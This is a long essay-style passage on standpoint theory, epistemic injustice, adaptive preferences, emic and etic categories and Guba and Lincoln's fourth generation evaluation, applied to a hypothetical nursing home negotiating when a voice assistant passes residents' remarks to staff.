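Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory* describes two criticisms of the theory. Critics say that it has to assume all members of an oppressed group share an essence, and that it claims far too much about what oppressed people know. The first criticism has some basis. Hartsock conceded in her original paper that her search for what women have in common could hide the experiences of lesbians and women of colour. Wylie replies in *Why Standpoint Matters* that a viable standpoint theory can't define groups by an essence or assume that people automatically know better because of their position. In the nursing home, a retired judge and a retired cleaner may have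 little in common, but both sleep in a room with the assistant, and that shared situation is enough for them to learn from.

This makes the theory easier to defend but weakens the case for a fixed bonus. If residents may know better but don't always, the investigator has to find out topic by topic whether they do, and she can then rely on her findings instead of using their position as a proxy. The theory is still a good guide to where to start. Its advocates consider marginalised positions productive starting points for questions about the privileged as well. She could begin with residents' accounts of the night and then ask the managers about their paperwork, including why the forms record a complaint as resolved when the resident has merely stopped complaining, though she might still conclude that the managers were right.

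The investigator's position also shapes what she knows. *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the field's central concept as situated knowledge, meaning knowledge that reflects the particular perspective of the person who has it. An investigator who has never depended on strangers for a bath sees privacy from a perspective that is unusual in the home.

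Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of injustice. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. A manager who assumes that old people get muddled may dismiss an accurate report that the assistant repeated something to a resident's son. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand an experience, or to explain it to others, because their society lacks a shared concept for it. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for her reason, so she put it down as personal, and the office refused her claim. She later met with other women who had had similar experiences, and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment".

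One objection is that testimonial injustice is a deficit of credibility, and correcting it only restores the credibility people should have had. Fricker asks listeners to correct for their prejudice, and believing someone more than the evidence warrants would be a new mistake. But an investigator can't know exactly how much she discounts what other people say, so if she has a record of disbelieving residents, leaning towards them may bring her closer to the truth. She can also lean too far. The philosopher Emmalon Davis has argued that excessive credibility can wrong people too, for instance when others treat one person as the spokesperson for her whole group. This could happen if one of the six residents who speak the home's main language poorly were asked to explain to a meeting how foreigners feel about machines.

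Gaile Pohlhaus criticises Fricker's idea of a conceptual gap on different grounds, arguing that marginalised people often have good concepts for their experience, which more powerful people refuse to learn. This fits the nursing home, where residents have a clear phrase, "being reported on", but the managers' forms have no box for it. The remedy is then to use the residents' phrase. Giving their opinions extra weight wouldn't achieve that if the investigator had already translated them into the language of safety monitoring.

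Respect for persons is a moral principle and would apply even if residents knew nothing that managers didn't. The Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, takes it to mean that researchers should treat people as able to run their own lives and protect those who are less able to. But managers and care workers deserve respect too, so the principle doesn't obviously favour the less powerful. It also doesn't require an investigator to agree with everything a 90-year-old resident says. That would be polite at best, because people usually argue with those they take seriously.

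A defender can answer that the rule affects some people more than others. It determines what information leaves a resident's bedroom, while for a manager it mostly changes what there is to read in the morning. That is a good reason to give residents a strong say, and perhaps a veto over sharing some of what they tell the assistant, but it has little to do with power. A rich resident whose family could get the manager dismissed has the same claim as a poor resident, and a badly paid gardener who never talks to the assistant has a weaker claim than either.

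These arguments support making more effort to listen to less powerful people, trusting them more about what they live with, and giving them a strong say over their own rooms, but not taking a resident's word for how the software works.

### When people's own accounts mislead

The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), studied people who come to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The fox doesn't notice that its wishes have changed, so he distinguishes its case from deliberately learning to do without. The economist Amartya Sen drew on a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were more deprived. Martha Nussbaum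 wrote about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Women there earned less than men for heavier work and had no prospect of promotion, and Jayamma had accepted this as how things were. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing, and Nussbaum drew up a list of central human capabilities as an independent standard.

A resident who has spent eleven years in institutions might tell the investigator, "I don't mind what they know. They know everything anyway." The pupils who told Darling they liked her task may only have been polite, but this resident means what she says, so rewording the question probably won't help.

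An investigator can use this idea to dismiss any preference she dislikes. For example, she can take a resident's objection to monitoring at face value but record acceptance as an adaptation, so that no answer counts in favour of monitoring. In Guba and Lincoln's comparison of the four schools, critical theorists set out to replace people's "ignorance and misapprehensions" with insight, which gives the inquirer an authoritative role. Constructivists see her as a facilitator, and an investigator who diagnoses other people's preferences has moved some way from that role towards the authoritative one.

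Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the concept of adaptive preferences but removes much of the justification for overruling people. She argues that people with adaptive preferences usually remain able to choose, that adaptation typically affects only some of their preferences, and that many are making a reasonable trade-off between bad options. She considers a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose under bad conditions, and would probably be given up under better conditions and after reflection. An investigator who suspects such a preference therefore has reason to improve the person's conditions and talk to her. The home could pass on only emergencies for three months, then ask the resident again. If she still doesn't mind, the investigator should take her at her word, though three months may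 be too short after eleven years.

Powerful people also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A manager who has worked with too few staff for a decade may sincerely prefer an assistant that listens for residents at night over a care worker who looks in on them, because she long ago stopped thinking of the care worker as a possibility. An investigator who questions only the residents' preferences is not giving residents and managers equal consideration.

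Factual error seems a simpler reason to keep the outside view. People can be wrong about what a system does, whatever their position in life. But a statement may look false only because the investigator has misunderstood it. Serpell (1990), in *Audience Culture and Psychological Explanation*, discusses *nzelu*, a word in the Chewa language of southern Africa that psychologists translate roughly as intelligence. Chewa adults include social qualities in it, and a Western psychologist may say they confuse intelligence with cooperativeness. Serpell thinks this misrepresents the concept if the social qualities are part of it. He compares the psychologist to an English speaker who hears the tones of Hokkien Chinese, which distinguish words, as a "sing-song" way of talking.

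A resident might say that her voice assistant listens all the time. An engineer would answer that it records only after someone says its name. The resident is wrong if she meant that it records everything, but right if she meant that it could hear her whenever she speaks, since it has to listen for its name. The investigator should find out which she meant before correcting her.

Guba and Lincoln raise a more general doubt about using data to correct accounts. Their guidelines warn against importing findings from conventional studies as hard facts because, in constructivist terms, the data can change with the interpreter's view. This is reasonable advice about what a count of messages means, but it is much harder to accept when the question is whether a particular message went to the resident's son.

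Some effects are invisible to everyone taking part. Suppose that every resident mentions one near-fall a month, and that the assistant misses 40% of the mentions by the six residents who speak the language poorly and 5% of those by the other 74. Each month it then misses about 2.4 mentions from the six and 3.7 from the rest. The six make up 7.5% of the residents but account for 39% of the missed mentions. None of the residents could know this, since each would notice at most that nobody came, and might conclude that the nurse was busy. An investigator could find the pattern by counting, as Harris did with calf deaths.

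The investigator also finds only the patterns she looks for. She may not think to break the figures down by language until one of the six remarks that the machine never understands what she says. So her count often depends on an insider suspecting a pattern first.

An outside view can also protect minorities within a group, because the account attributed to the group is often the majority's. Serpell describes a Mexican research programme that sought to base a national psychology on statements that most people in the culture believe. He doubts that it could reflect the concerns of indigenous minorities. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made a related point about women in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, warning that a society that defers to a group's traditions may be deferring to its older men. Similarly, an investigator who reports that "the residents" want privacy at night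 may have met mostly those who are steady on their feet.

However, outside investigators favour dissenters who share their own values. An investigator who cares about privacy will readily find a silenced minority of residents who want more of it. She may be slower to find the resident who fell last winter, lay on the floor until morning, and now wants the assistant to share everything with everyone. One safeguard is to look for dissent on both sides of each question and to ask dissenters what they want before speaking for them.

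### Berry's route to shared categories

In *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, the psychologist John Berry describes a tension between studying one culture closely and comparing many, and argues that researchers can combine the two. They start with an imposed etic, a concept or test from their own culture that they apply elsewhere as a first approximation. They then do emic work, studying the behaviour in each culture on its own terms. Finally, they compare the results and keep what the cultures have in common, which Berry calls a derived etic.

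A test from Berry's field shows why the emic work is necessary. Psychologists have measured how well people can separate an object from its surroundings by asking them to find a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Serpell points out that the test also requires practice in reading pictures. This may make little difference to the scores where most people have had that practice, but in some African societies people's experience with pictures varies much more, and the test may mainly measure that experience. A researcher who relied on the imposed test would report a difference in how people think, although much of it came from how often they had looked at drawings.

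In *Culture + Behaviour + Comparison = Cross-Cultural Psychology* (2019), Berry later described the work in slightly different steps. Researchers choose settings relevant to the behaviour they want to explain, do fieldwork there, form hypotheses, assess individuals with suitable methods, and compare. He sums this up as studying culture first, then psychology, then making comparisons. But researchers select the settings for their relevance to a theory, so they bring an outside view to the fieldwork however early it starts.

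In the nursing home, the imposed etic might be a developer's list with entries such as "privacy violation" and "safety incident". The emic work would show which distinctions people there draw. Residents might separate what the night nurse may know from what the day staff may know, while care workers might separate mentioning something at the change of shift from writing it down. By comparing these distinctions, the investigator might find that both groups care whether information reaches people who will act on it or people who will judge someone by it. She could then use "passing on for help" and "passing on for judgement" as shared categories, and would have to check with the managers whether they recognise the difference.

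Shared categories can also come from the less powerful group. Berry (2011), in *Cross Cultural Psychology*, treats Western psychology as one local psychology among others. Studies applying non-Western concepts of emotion and personality to Western samples have tended to replicate the original findings. If the investigator tries the residents' phrase "being reported on" with the care workers, they may realise that the managers read the same messages to find out what residents say about the staff. She would then know something about the care workers' situation that she would not have learnt from "safety monitoring" or "privacy".

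The scheme has serious critics. Berry himself coined the term "pseudo-etic" for categories that only appear to be impartial, and Serpell thinks these are common. For example, the concept of work presupposes leisure as a recognised alternative, and the concept of an educated person presupposes something like schools. A researcher who uses either word in a society without leisure or schools is stretching her own culture's concept to fit. Serpell also notes that psychologists have reversed the comparison with linguistics. A phonetic record contains finer detail than a phonemic one, whereas psychologists' etic categories are broad abstractions such as the need for achievement. The psychologist Gustav Jahoda called the distinction "a delusion and a snare" in cross-cultural research, partly because writers used "etic" for both a measuring technique and the thing measured. Oddly, this meant that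 a concept could count as etic only after researchers had adapted its measures to each culture from within.

Few of these critics wanted to go back to imposing tests on people. Serpell kept the emic-etic contrast for describing a researcher's standpoint and criteria. Morris, Leung and colleagues (1999), in *Views from inside and outside*, use research on judgements of fairness to argue that emic and etic work stimulate each other's progress.

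Cross-cultural psychologists use a derived etic to compare groups, so it includes only the categories the groups share. This is a problem for a value specification, which may also need to include what only one group cares about. Suppose only residents feel that things said in the dark are more private than things said at lunch. That distinction is useless for comparing residents with managers, but it may be the most important one in the home. The investigator can use the shared categories to help the groups talk to each other, but she should also keep the residents' distinction for use in the specification.

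She should also choose the final categories with their readers in mind. Serpell describes psychological explanation as involving the person it is about, its author and its audience. He argues that it is hard to justify keeping the people under study from understanding the theory about them, because that implies that others are more deserving of the power that comes from understanding it. Residents who can't recognise their concerns in the shared categories won't be able to tell whether anyone has misused those categories.

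### A working rule

The investigator could combine these arguments in a rule of thumb: participants have the most authority over what a practice means to them, evidence settles what happens, and neither is enough to settle what should be done. Because the rule sorts claims by their content, regardless of who makes them, it differs from the proposal that the public should set an AI system's aims and experts write its rules. Under this rule of thumb, residents can supply evidence, and the managers have the most authority over what monitoring means to them.

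| Claim in the nursing home | What the investigator should mainly rely on | What could change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| A resident: "It feels like being reported on." | The resident's account | The resident's second thoughts |
| A manager: "It only tells us about falls." | The record of messages | Gaps or errors in the record |
| A manager: "Residents don't mind." | The residents' accounts | Signs of fear or adaptation |
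| A resident: "My daughter can hear me through it." | A test of the device | A fault that the test missed |
| A care worker: "We should hear about every fall." | Both, together with reasons for and against | A better argument |

Suppose the record for one month contains 200 messages, of which 44 concern falls or pain, 118 are complaints about staff and 38 are about other things. The manager who said that the assistant only reported falls was mistaken, however sincere she was. The residents who thought it told staff everything may be mistaken too, if they had thousands of conversations with it that month. A resident may still feel reported on, and a manager who cites the figures to tell her that she isn't has confused what the messages contain with what she experiences. Likewise, if managers lie awake feeling responsible for every fall, residents can't refute that by pointing out how few falls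 there are.

The home also can't make the decision from the figures alone. If messages about falls bring help 20 minutes earlier on average, it still has to decide whether that is worth the loss of private conversation, and for whom. A resident has authority over what the practice means to her, but that doesn't settle the decision either, because her neighbour may want the help.

The rule works less well where questions of meaning and fact mix. A care worker may count a fall every time a resident ends up on the floor, while a resident who slid off the bed and got up again says that she "sat down badly". "Fall" looks like a plain description, as "work" does in Serpell's example, but people have to agree on what it means before the evidence can settle how many falls there were. Until they do, the investigator should publish both counts.

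People's understanding of a practice can also change how they behave. Suppose residents learn about the messages, and the number about falls drops from 44 to 22 the next month. There may have been fewer falls, as a manager could reasonably conclude, or residents may have stopped mentioning them, roughly as the night care workers would have predicted. The record is accurate either way, but it is no longer a reliable measure of falls. An independent count, such as the number of bruises the doctor sees, would help decide between the two explanations.

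Participants' authority over meaning is least reliable as a guide when they are most likely to have adapted to their circumstances. The resident who doesn't mind what the staff know has the most authority over what the practice means to her, but her long years in institutions are the reason to doubt her account. Khader's approach helps if the home can improve the conditions and ask her again. If it can't, the investigator has to choose between trusting the resident and protecting her, and the rule doesn't settle that choice.

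It gives even less help when participants disagree about the meaning or can't express it. Fifty residents may feel spied on while thirty feel looked after. Each has authority over her own experience, but nobody has it over what the practice means to "the residents", and the specification may need a single default setting. Separate settings for each room would solve part of this, but not for married couples who share a room. A resident with advanced dementia might ask the assistant not to tell anyone that she fell, and ten minutes later have forgotten both the fall and the request. The evidence may show that she has hurt her hip. The staff can learn something from her request about what being found out means to her, but somebody else will have to decide how long it should bind them.

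## Running the rounds of interpretation and negotiation

A single default setting for the assistant can't satisfy both the fifty residents who feel spied on and the thirty who feel looked after. The investigator has no authority to choose for them, and a vote would only let the fifty overrule the thirty. Guba and Lincoln propose that the parties first bring out what each of them means and then test those meanings against one another. They call this the hermeneutic dialectic process, where "hermeneutic" refers to interpreting the meanings and "dialectic" to confronting them with one another. They call the person who runs it the evaluator because they developed the process for judging programmes and organisations.

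### From responsive evaluation to negotiation

In the early 1970s, most educational researchers preferred to judge a teaching programme by stating its objectives, testing pupils before and after it, and reporting the gain. In *Program Evaluation Particularly Responsive Evaluation*, Stake (1975) called such plans preordinate and recommended responsive evaluation instead. A responsive evaluator looks at what happens in a programme more than at what its planners intended. She supplies the information her audiences need, and when she reports success or failure, she refers to the different values of the people involved. Stake accepted some loss of precision in measurement in the hope that those people would find the results more useful.

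He organised his studies around issues, which he found by talking to pupils, parents, taxpayers, sponsors and staff. In the nursing home, a manager can write down an objective such as "reach residents 20% faster after a fall" before the assistant arrives. But an issue, such as some residents having stopped mentioning pain at night, comes up only after somebody has talked to them.

Stake also tried a form of confrontation on paper. He and two colleagues ended their report on an institute in Minneapolis and St Paul with a page of the most positive claims anyone could reasonably make for it and a page of the most damaging charges. They left the reader to decide. He later thought each side should also have written a reply to the other's page.

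In Stake's version the evaluator still decides which questions matter most. Guba and Lincoln started from the responsive approach in *Effective Evaluation* (1981), then extended it in response to criticism from practitioners and theorists. *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989) gives much of the evaluator's choice of questions to the stakeholders. The title refers to their history of the field, in which evaluators first measured, then described, then judged, and should now negotiate.

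### How a circle works

A circle in the 1989 book is a chain of individual interviews, so its members may never meet. Bard, Antunes and colleagues used the method to evaluate mental-health services for crack users in southern Brazil, and they describe the steps in *Stigma and prejudice* (2016). The evaluator asks the first respondent an open question, in this study about the care that crack users received in the municipality. She analyses the answer and writes up its main topics, values and concerns as a first construction. The second respondent answers the same question in his own way before she introduces the first respondent's topics and asks what he thinks of them. She writes a second construction from the two interviews, takes it to the third respondent, and continues until everyone in the circle has spoken.

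Under the 1989 book's rule for choosing the next person, the evaluator asks the first respondent to name somebody who sees the matter as differently as possible.

In the nursing home, the first resident says that the assistant tells on her. She minds most that the care worker who washes her can read what she has said about being washed. When the evaluator asks who would disagree, she names the man across the corridor, who lay on the floor until morning last winter and, she says, wants the assistant to tell everybody everything. He confirms this. When the evaluator brings up her complaint, after some thought he says he wouldn't want his own care worker to read such things either. The second construction now includes a distinction that neither resident had made alone, between messages that bring help and messages that reach the person complained about.

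It matters that he speaks before he hears her topics, because otherwise the night on the floor might not have come up.

The chain gives early respondents more influence on the topics and exposes late ones to less criticism. In a circle of 12, eleven people comment on the first respondent's account, five on the seventh's and nobody on the last one's. If everyone commented on everyone else, there would be 12 × 11 = 132 reactions, but one trip round the circle produces only 66. Taking the final construction back to each person for a second, shorter visit supplies most of the missing reactions.

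Separate interviews suit a nursing home well. An interpreter is needed only for the residents who require one. Residents who tire after forty minutes can take part, as can those who wouldn't criticise the night staff in front of their neighbours. The drawback is that each person learns the others' views only through the evaluator's summaries.

### Conditions for taking part

Before the first interview, Guba and Lincoln want a written contract in which the stakeholder groups and, above all, the client accept several conditions. The parties must act with integrity, be minimally able to communicate, and commit the necessary time and energy. They must also be willing to share power, consider change and reconsider their own values. The home applies the communication condition only to those who negotiate.

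Managers' willingness to share power means little until they say which decisions they will share. If the law requires the home to report certain injuries, or if the supplier can't switch off a function, the evaluator should tell everyone at the start, because people who find out after six weeks of interviews won't easily trust her again. *Thinking beyond Measurement, Description and Judgment* (Moreau and Clarkin, 2012), which plans how children's hospitals could use the method, proposes giving everyone involved a copy of the contract so that they can see who started the evaluation and why.

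Being ready to reconsider one's values is the hardest condition to accept. A resident may reasonably refuse to reconsider whether her bedroom is hers. Applied strictly, the condition would exclude the people with the firmest convictions, who often have the most at stake. Asking people to listen to reasons against their position and answer them is more sensible. Guba and Lincoln acknowledge that people can make false commitments, and no one can tell from a signature which commitments are false.

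The contract contains a tentative schedule and a budget but no fixed design. The evaluator can't list her questions in advance if the respondents are going to supply them.

### From three lists to one

The 2001 guidelines begin with separate circles for each stakeholder group. The nursing home sets up a circle of 12 residents, including two of the six who speak the main language poorly, and a circle of 10 care workers. The home has only five managers, so all of them form a smaller circle than Guba and Lincoln recommend.

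Each circle collects claims, concerns and issues. In the 1989 definitions that Moreau and Clarkin quote, a claim is anything a stakeholder says in favour of the thing under evaluation, a concern is anything said against it, and an issue is a state of affairs that reasonable people may disagree about. For example, "It got the nurse to me in five minutes" is a claim, "it tells on me" is a concern, and whether relatives should hear about falls is an issue.

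Once a circle has its own account, the evaluator adds hers and the other material she has collected. The members then set aside what they agree on, rank the points they disagree on, and say what they would need to know to get further. Finally, each circle chooses representatives for a joint circle. In this example, the residents send five, the care workers four and the managers two.

The representatives bring 14 items from the residents, 11 from the care workers and 7 from the managers, 32 in total. One item came from all three groups and six others came from two groups each, so the joint list has 24. The evaluator should merge two items only if the people who raised them accept a common wording. A hasty merger can hide a difference like the one between the two CALMA groups' uses of "bias".

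At their first meeting, the representatives agree on 15 of the 24 items. They rank the other nine together. Guba and Lincoln insist that stakeholders take part in the ranking because nobody can afford to investigate everything, and whoever chooses what to investigate can quietly drop questions that some groups care about. The home has money to look into seven items, so the two ranked lowest have to wait.

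The evaluator gathers the information and arranges training for anyone who can't yet use it. She might give the residents an afternoon to see the messages the assistant has sent about them. Managers may need training too, and one who spends a night in an empty room talking to the assistant will probably learn something that isn't in the reports. The evaluator then draws up an agenda that lists the competing accounts of each item, with the evidence for and against them, and tries it out on the participants before the negotiation starts.

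New information settles five of the seven items. Two remain in dispute, so four stay open, including the two that nobody investigated.

| Result | First wording | Wording after negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed (15 items) | Residents: "I want to know what it says about me." Care workers: "They ask us what it told us." Managers: "Transparency of notifications." | "When the assistant sends staff a message, it tells the resident what the message says, at once or, in an emergency, as soon as help has arrived." |
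| Settled by new information (5 items) | Residents: "My son can read it all." | "Relatives cannot read the messages. The home cancels a worker's access on the day she leaves." |
| Open (4 items) | Care workers: "We should hear about every fall." Residents: "If I'm up again, it's my business." | "If a resident says she fell, is unhurt and asks the assistant to keep it to itself, should the night nurse hear about it?" |

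The agreed item in the table is the one all three groups had raised. The residents' representatives didn't recognise their concern in "transparency of notifications", so the managers dropped the phrase. The first joint draft had the assistant tell the resident before it told the staff. A care worker pointed out that this would delay the nurse while the assistant read a message aloud to somebody lying on the floor, so the representatives added the exception for emergencies.

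To check the residents' fear that their sons and daughters could read the messages, the evaluator got a list of everyone who had opened them in the past three months. It included no relatives, but it did include a care worker who had left the home in the spring and whose password still worked. The residents were right that an unauthorized person could read the messages, but wrong about who it was. If the evaluator had simply told them that relatives had no access, she would have corrected their mistake without finding out about the care worker.

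The question about falls narrowed but stayed open. The representatives agreed that the nurse should hear if the resident is hurt, has hit her head or can't get up. The evaluator also found that one in ten residents who fell without being hurt had a serious fall within the month. Both sides accepted the figure, but the care workers thought it was a good reason to tell the nurse, while the residents' representatives thought that nine people would lose their privacy for the sake of one.

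The evaluator writes one or more case reports on all this, since each group needs to read about its own concerns and any concerns of other groups that affect it. She makes no recommendations of her own and includes conclusions only if the stakeholders concerned agree with them. She also has to explain the reports to anyone who can't understand them alone, which in the home may mean reading them aloud in a second language. The process then pauses until there is a reason, such as a new version of the assistant's software, to return to the open items.

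### What counts as consensus

For Guba and Lincoln, an item has consensus when the parties no longer hold competing constructions of it, and no set percentage is required. The parties can then stop discussing the item, but they keep it for action only if they also agree on what to do. For example, the managers and residents might agree that complaints about staff shouldn't reach the person complained about, without knowing who should receive them. The final forum succeeds only if it leads to action steps.

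For the nursing home, agreement can mean that every representative accepts the same wording, including what the assistant or the staff will do, and that nobody maintains an objection after hearing the answers to it. A ten-to-one vote would therefore leave the item open. People may accept the wording for different reasons. A manager may want residents to hear their messages to avoid complaints, while the residents want to hear them because the messages are about them.

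Such a strict standard lets one stubborn person keep an item open forever. If the assistant keeps its current setting in the meantime, anyone who likes that setting has no reason to agree to anything. The participants should therefore decide at the start what the assistant will do while an item is open, preferably something that none of the groups would want to keep.

According to Guba and Lincoln, only new information or more sophisticated analysis can reduce a disagreement. The item about falls casts some doubt on this, since both sides had the same information and understood it. They could still strike a bargain, for instance that the nurse hears about a fall without injury in the morning but not during the night. That would settle what the assistant does without changing how either side sees the fall, so it would not be the joint construction Guba and Lincoln hope for. It seems honest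 to record a bargain as an agreed action with the two accounts beside it, because the agreement may not last if one side's circumstances change.

An agreement between eleven representatives also doesn't mean that the home agrees. Ninety-eight of its 125 people were in none of the circles.

### What evaluators have done with the method

According to Huebner and Betts (1999) in *Examining fourth generation evaluation*, most debates about the method in the 1990s concerned hypothetical difficulties. They tried the method as one of the first steps in a joint university and community project on young people. They found that it brought in several groups of stakeholders, exposed them to several perspectives and won early support for later programmes. They also had difficulty deciding who the stakeholders were and showing that the process had taught participants anything or given them more power.

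Huebner's (1995) dissertation, *A constructivist approach to evaluation methodology*, seems to come from the same work, and Betts chaired her committee. The participants were ten men and ten women from a city in the American Southwest: teenagers, parents, school staff and other members of the community. They agreed that positive youth development means helping young people become competent and acquire the attitudes and qualities associated with resiliency. Huebner faced ethical dilemmas over the inclusion of stakeholders and decisions about programmes.

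Her participants were discussing a concept before any programme existed, and few people would object to young people being competent and resilient. People agree less easily when their agreement decides who reads a message at night. "Resiliency" also sounds like a psychologist's word. The teenagers may have said something different that she translated for her readers, which would be fine in a dissertation but not in a rule for an AI system, because the system would act on the translated word. Still, her advice to go through the process before starting a programme applies to the nursing home, since staff who are used to reading the messages will be less willing to give up access.

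Participants in the Brazilian study had more to lose. Bard and colleagues spent 189 hours in the services before evaluating anything. They then interviewed 10 crack users, 11 relatives, 8 staff members and 7 managers individually and transcribed the interviews. After introducing additional material, they presented the results to the participants, who could change or confirm them. The material fell into twelve themes, including access to services and the media's treatment of crack, but the article covers only stigma and prejudice.

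The study shows that researchers can complete the procedure with 36 people, some of them in very difficult circumstances. It is less informative about the negotiation. The results cover what participants said about prejudice, but not which interpretations they changed after seeing them. The quotations come from six people, whom the article identifies only by number, and none of the six speaks as somebody who uses crack. One describes how patients in a therapy group introduce themselves as drinking "only alcohol", and another calls for an end to the image of the crack user as a zombie. These remarks are sympathetic, but they sound like those of professionals. The users may have influenced the joint construction a great deal, but a reader can't identify their words in the published results.

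Tchamba's *Application of the Fourth Generation or Constructivist Evaluation to Health Benefits* describes a much smaller application. Tchamba asked nine physician assistants in the United States how they saw the health effects of moderate drinking. She used her analysis of each interview to guide the next, stopped when she was learning nothing new, and then sent her conclusions to the participants for confirmation. She found the analysis complex and messy but rewarding. Because all nine belonged to one profession, she ran only one circle and never reached the stage at which groups confront one another.

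The method has remained unusual. Lay and Papadopoulos (2007), in *An exploration of fourth generation evaluation in practice*, noted that evaluators still rarely preferred it to conventional approaches. It may have become somewhat more common in health services. *Non-medical prescribing of chemotherapy*, a study of who should be allowed to prescribe cancer drugs, describes it as growing in popularity. The reasons it gives for choosing the method are that everyone gets an equal voice and that the process itself helps bring about change. Moreau and Clarkin list further uses in nursing and maternity care but find little critical reflection on how they went. They suspect that medical journals resist publishing studies they consider unscientific. The available publications therefore don't show how often the method fails.

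### When to bring in the outside view, and when to stop

*Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* describes a project that reversed Guba and Lincoln's order by putting the outside view first. Before they met, participants received a sheet with the moral arguments for and against three policy options. A week before the discussion, they gave their first opinions in a short survey. At the meeting they heard a presentation on the background, marked their position on each option with a sticker on a poster, and then discussed each option for about an hour.

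This has advantages. Everybody arrives prepared, the meeting fits into a day, and the stickers record what people thought before others influenced them. But the researchers had already decided what the options were, which is reasonable if a health service has to choose between three policies. In the nursing home, the evaluator would have offered "share everything", "share emergencies" and "share nothing", and perhaps nobody would have mentioned that complaints about a care worker reach that care worker.

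The home can present the outside view in two stages, with facts first and arguments later. Residents need to know early on that the assistant sends messages, since otherwise they can't say what they think about it. The evaluator's arguments about consent and privacy can wait until the circles have their own lists. But some facts imply an argument, and starting a presentation with the number of broken hips last year would already favor one side.

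The evaluator can stop adding respondents to a circle when new ones only repeat what earlier ones said, or when their accounts have settled into positions that stay at odds. If the last three residents add nothing, a fourth probably won't either, unless the evaluator has been interviewing a group of friends. Moreau and Clarkin write that the joint negotiation can end when the participants reach some level of consensus or when the money runs out. The evaluator should report which of these happened, and should separate the two items in the home that nobody investigated from the two that people still disagreed about after learning all they could. More money would help with the first pair. With the second, the evaluator can reasonably stop once each side can state the other's reasons in a way that the other accepts.

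### Cost, steering and fatigue

Guba and Lincoln call the method very labour-intensive and say that its budget can only be a guess. In the nursing home, the evaluator would need roughly 160 hours, or four full weeks. Interviewing 27 people for an hour each, and analysing each interview for three hours before the next, takes 108 hours. Second visits of half an hour each add 13.5 hours, and four two-hour joint meetings, with a day's preparation for each, add another 40. Observing beforehand for as many hours as in the Brazilian study would more than double the evaluator's time. The ten care workers would spend 47 hours between them.

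Guba and Lincoln reply that the result is worth the trouble, because people are more likely to accept and use a solution that addresses their own concerns. Huebner also considers early support vital to a programme's success. None of them compared the method with a less demanding one, so the reply remains a plausible expectation. It is most convincing for rules that people can evade. If residents dislike the rule, they will stop talking to the assistant, and the home will have paid for a device they don't use. For a setting that anyone can change back the next day, such as the assistant's voice, a short questionnaire is enough.

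The evaluator's influence is a more serious worry, because she writes every construction and decides what to carry from one interview to the next. If the first resident says "it tells on me" and the second hears that his neighbour is worried about privacy, the first resident's point is already lost. The evaluator also has interests of her own. Stake observed that evaluators often gain much more from a favourable report than an unfavourable one. He knew many who concentrated, consciously or not, on matters where the programme was likely to look successful, and he admitted to doing so himself. In the home, the managers pay the evaluator. She may also have political commitments. A contributor to aea365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, praises Guba and Lincoln for openly advocating particular values, whereas most earlier theorists had claimed to be neutral or pluralist.

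Guba and Lincoln reply that the process exposes such influence. Respondents see the evaluator's interpretations almost immediately and can correct them, so false fronts are hard to keep up and favouritism by the evaluator is at least as easy to detect. This works quite well against distortion, provided the first resident sees how her words were used, but badly against omission, since nobody can object to the absence of a remark they never heard. Tchamba takes her participants' confirmation as evidence that she kept her bias in check, but people may also confirm a summary out of politeness, or because what it does contain is correct. The evaluator can reduce the danger by carrying people's own phrases from interview to interview and by keeping a list, open to everyone in the circle, of the points she left out and why. Before the first interview, she can also write down what she expects to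 find. If the final construction looks just like what she expected, somebody should go through the recordings again.

People may also agree because they are tired. A 90-year-old in the second hour of a meeting may say "yes, fine" so that she can go to lunch, and a care worker at the end of a night shift may do the same. The condition that everybody must commit time and energy makes this worse, because the people who tire soonest have also promised to keep going. Participants don't have to settle everything, though, and can leave an item open for the next cycle. An evaluator who pushes for agreement late in the day gives up one of the method's main advantages.

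Representatives sometimes speed up when they are tired. If they take ten minutes over each of the first ten agreed items and then ten minutes in total over the other five, those five may have been easy, or everyone may have wanted to leave. The evaluator can check by reading the five items aloud the next morning, when everyone is rested, and asking each representative separately whether she still accepts them. If one resident has changed her mind about one item, the home has fourteen agreed items and five open ones. This result is more accurate, though less impressive.

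## Preventing the stronger party from deciding the outcome

A resident who withdraws her agreement the morning after a meeting may have had time to think, or she may have agreed only because the manager across the table decides who moves to the floor with more supervision. Guba and Lincoln ask all parties to be willing to share power before they start, and Abma (2005), in *Responsive evaluation*, makes the same willingness a condition of dialogue. Residents have hardly any power to share, so this condition requires little of them. The main worry is managers who are unwilling to share theirs, because they can sign the contract without meaning it, or skip the evaluation and configure the assistant as they please.

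Abma met a mild form of the problem when she evaluated injury prevention at a dance academy and a conservatoire in Amsterdam. The schools' project group, the stronger party, wanted to interview only medical experts until the evaluators persuaded it to include students and teachers. But one conservatoire student later withdrew her interview because she feared sanctions, even though the directors had consented to the evaluation.

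### Objections to reasoned debate

Even without threats, some people have more influence in a discussion than others. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued this in *Against Deliberation* (1997), citing research on American juries. Jurors tended to choose men and people of higher status as leaders, and these people also talked more. Sanders thought that calls for calm and reasonable debate could make this inequality worse, because they give listeners a respectable excuse to ignore anyone who is angry or keeps returning to her own case. She proposed starting with testimony, in which people describe their situation and others listen, without having to look for common ground.

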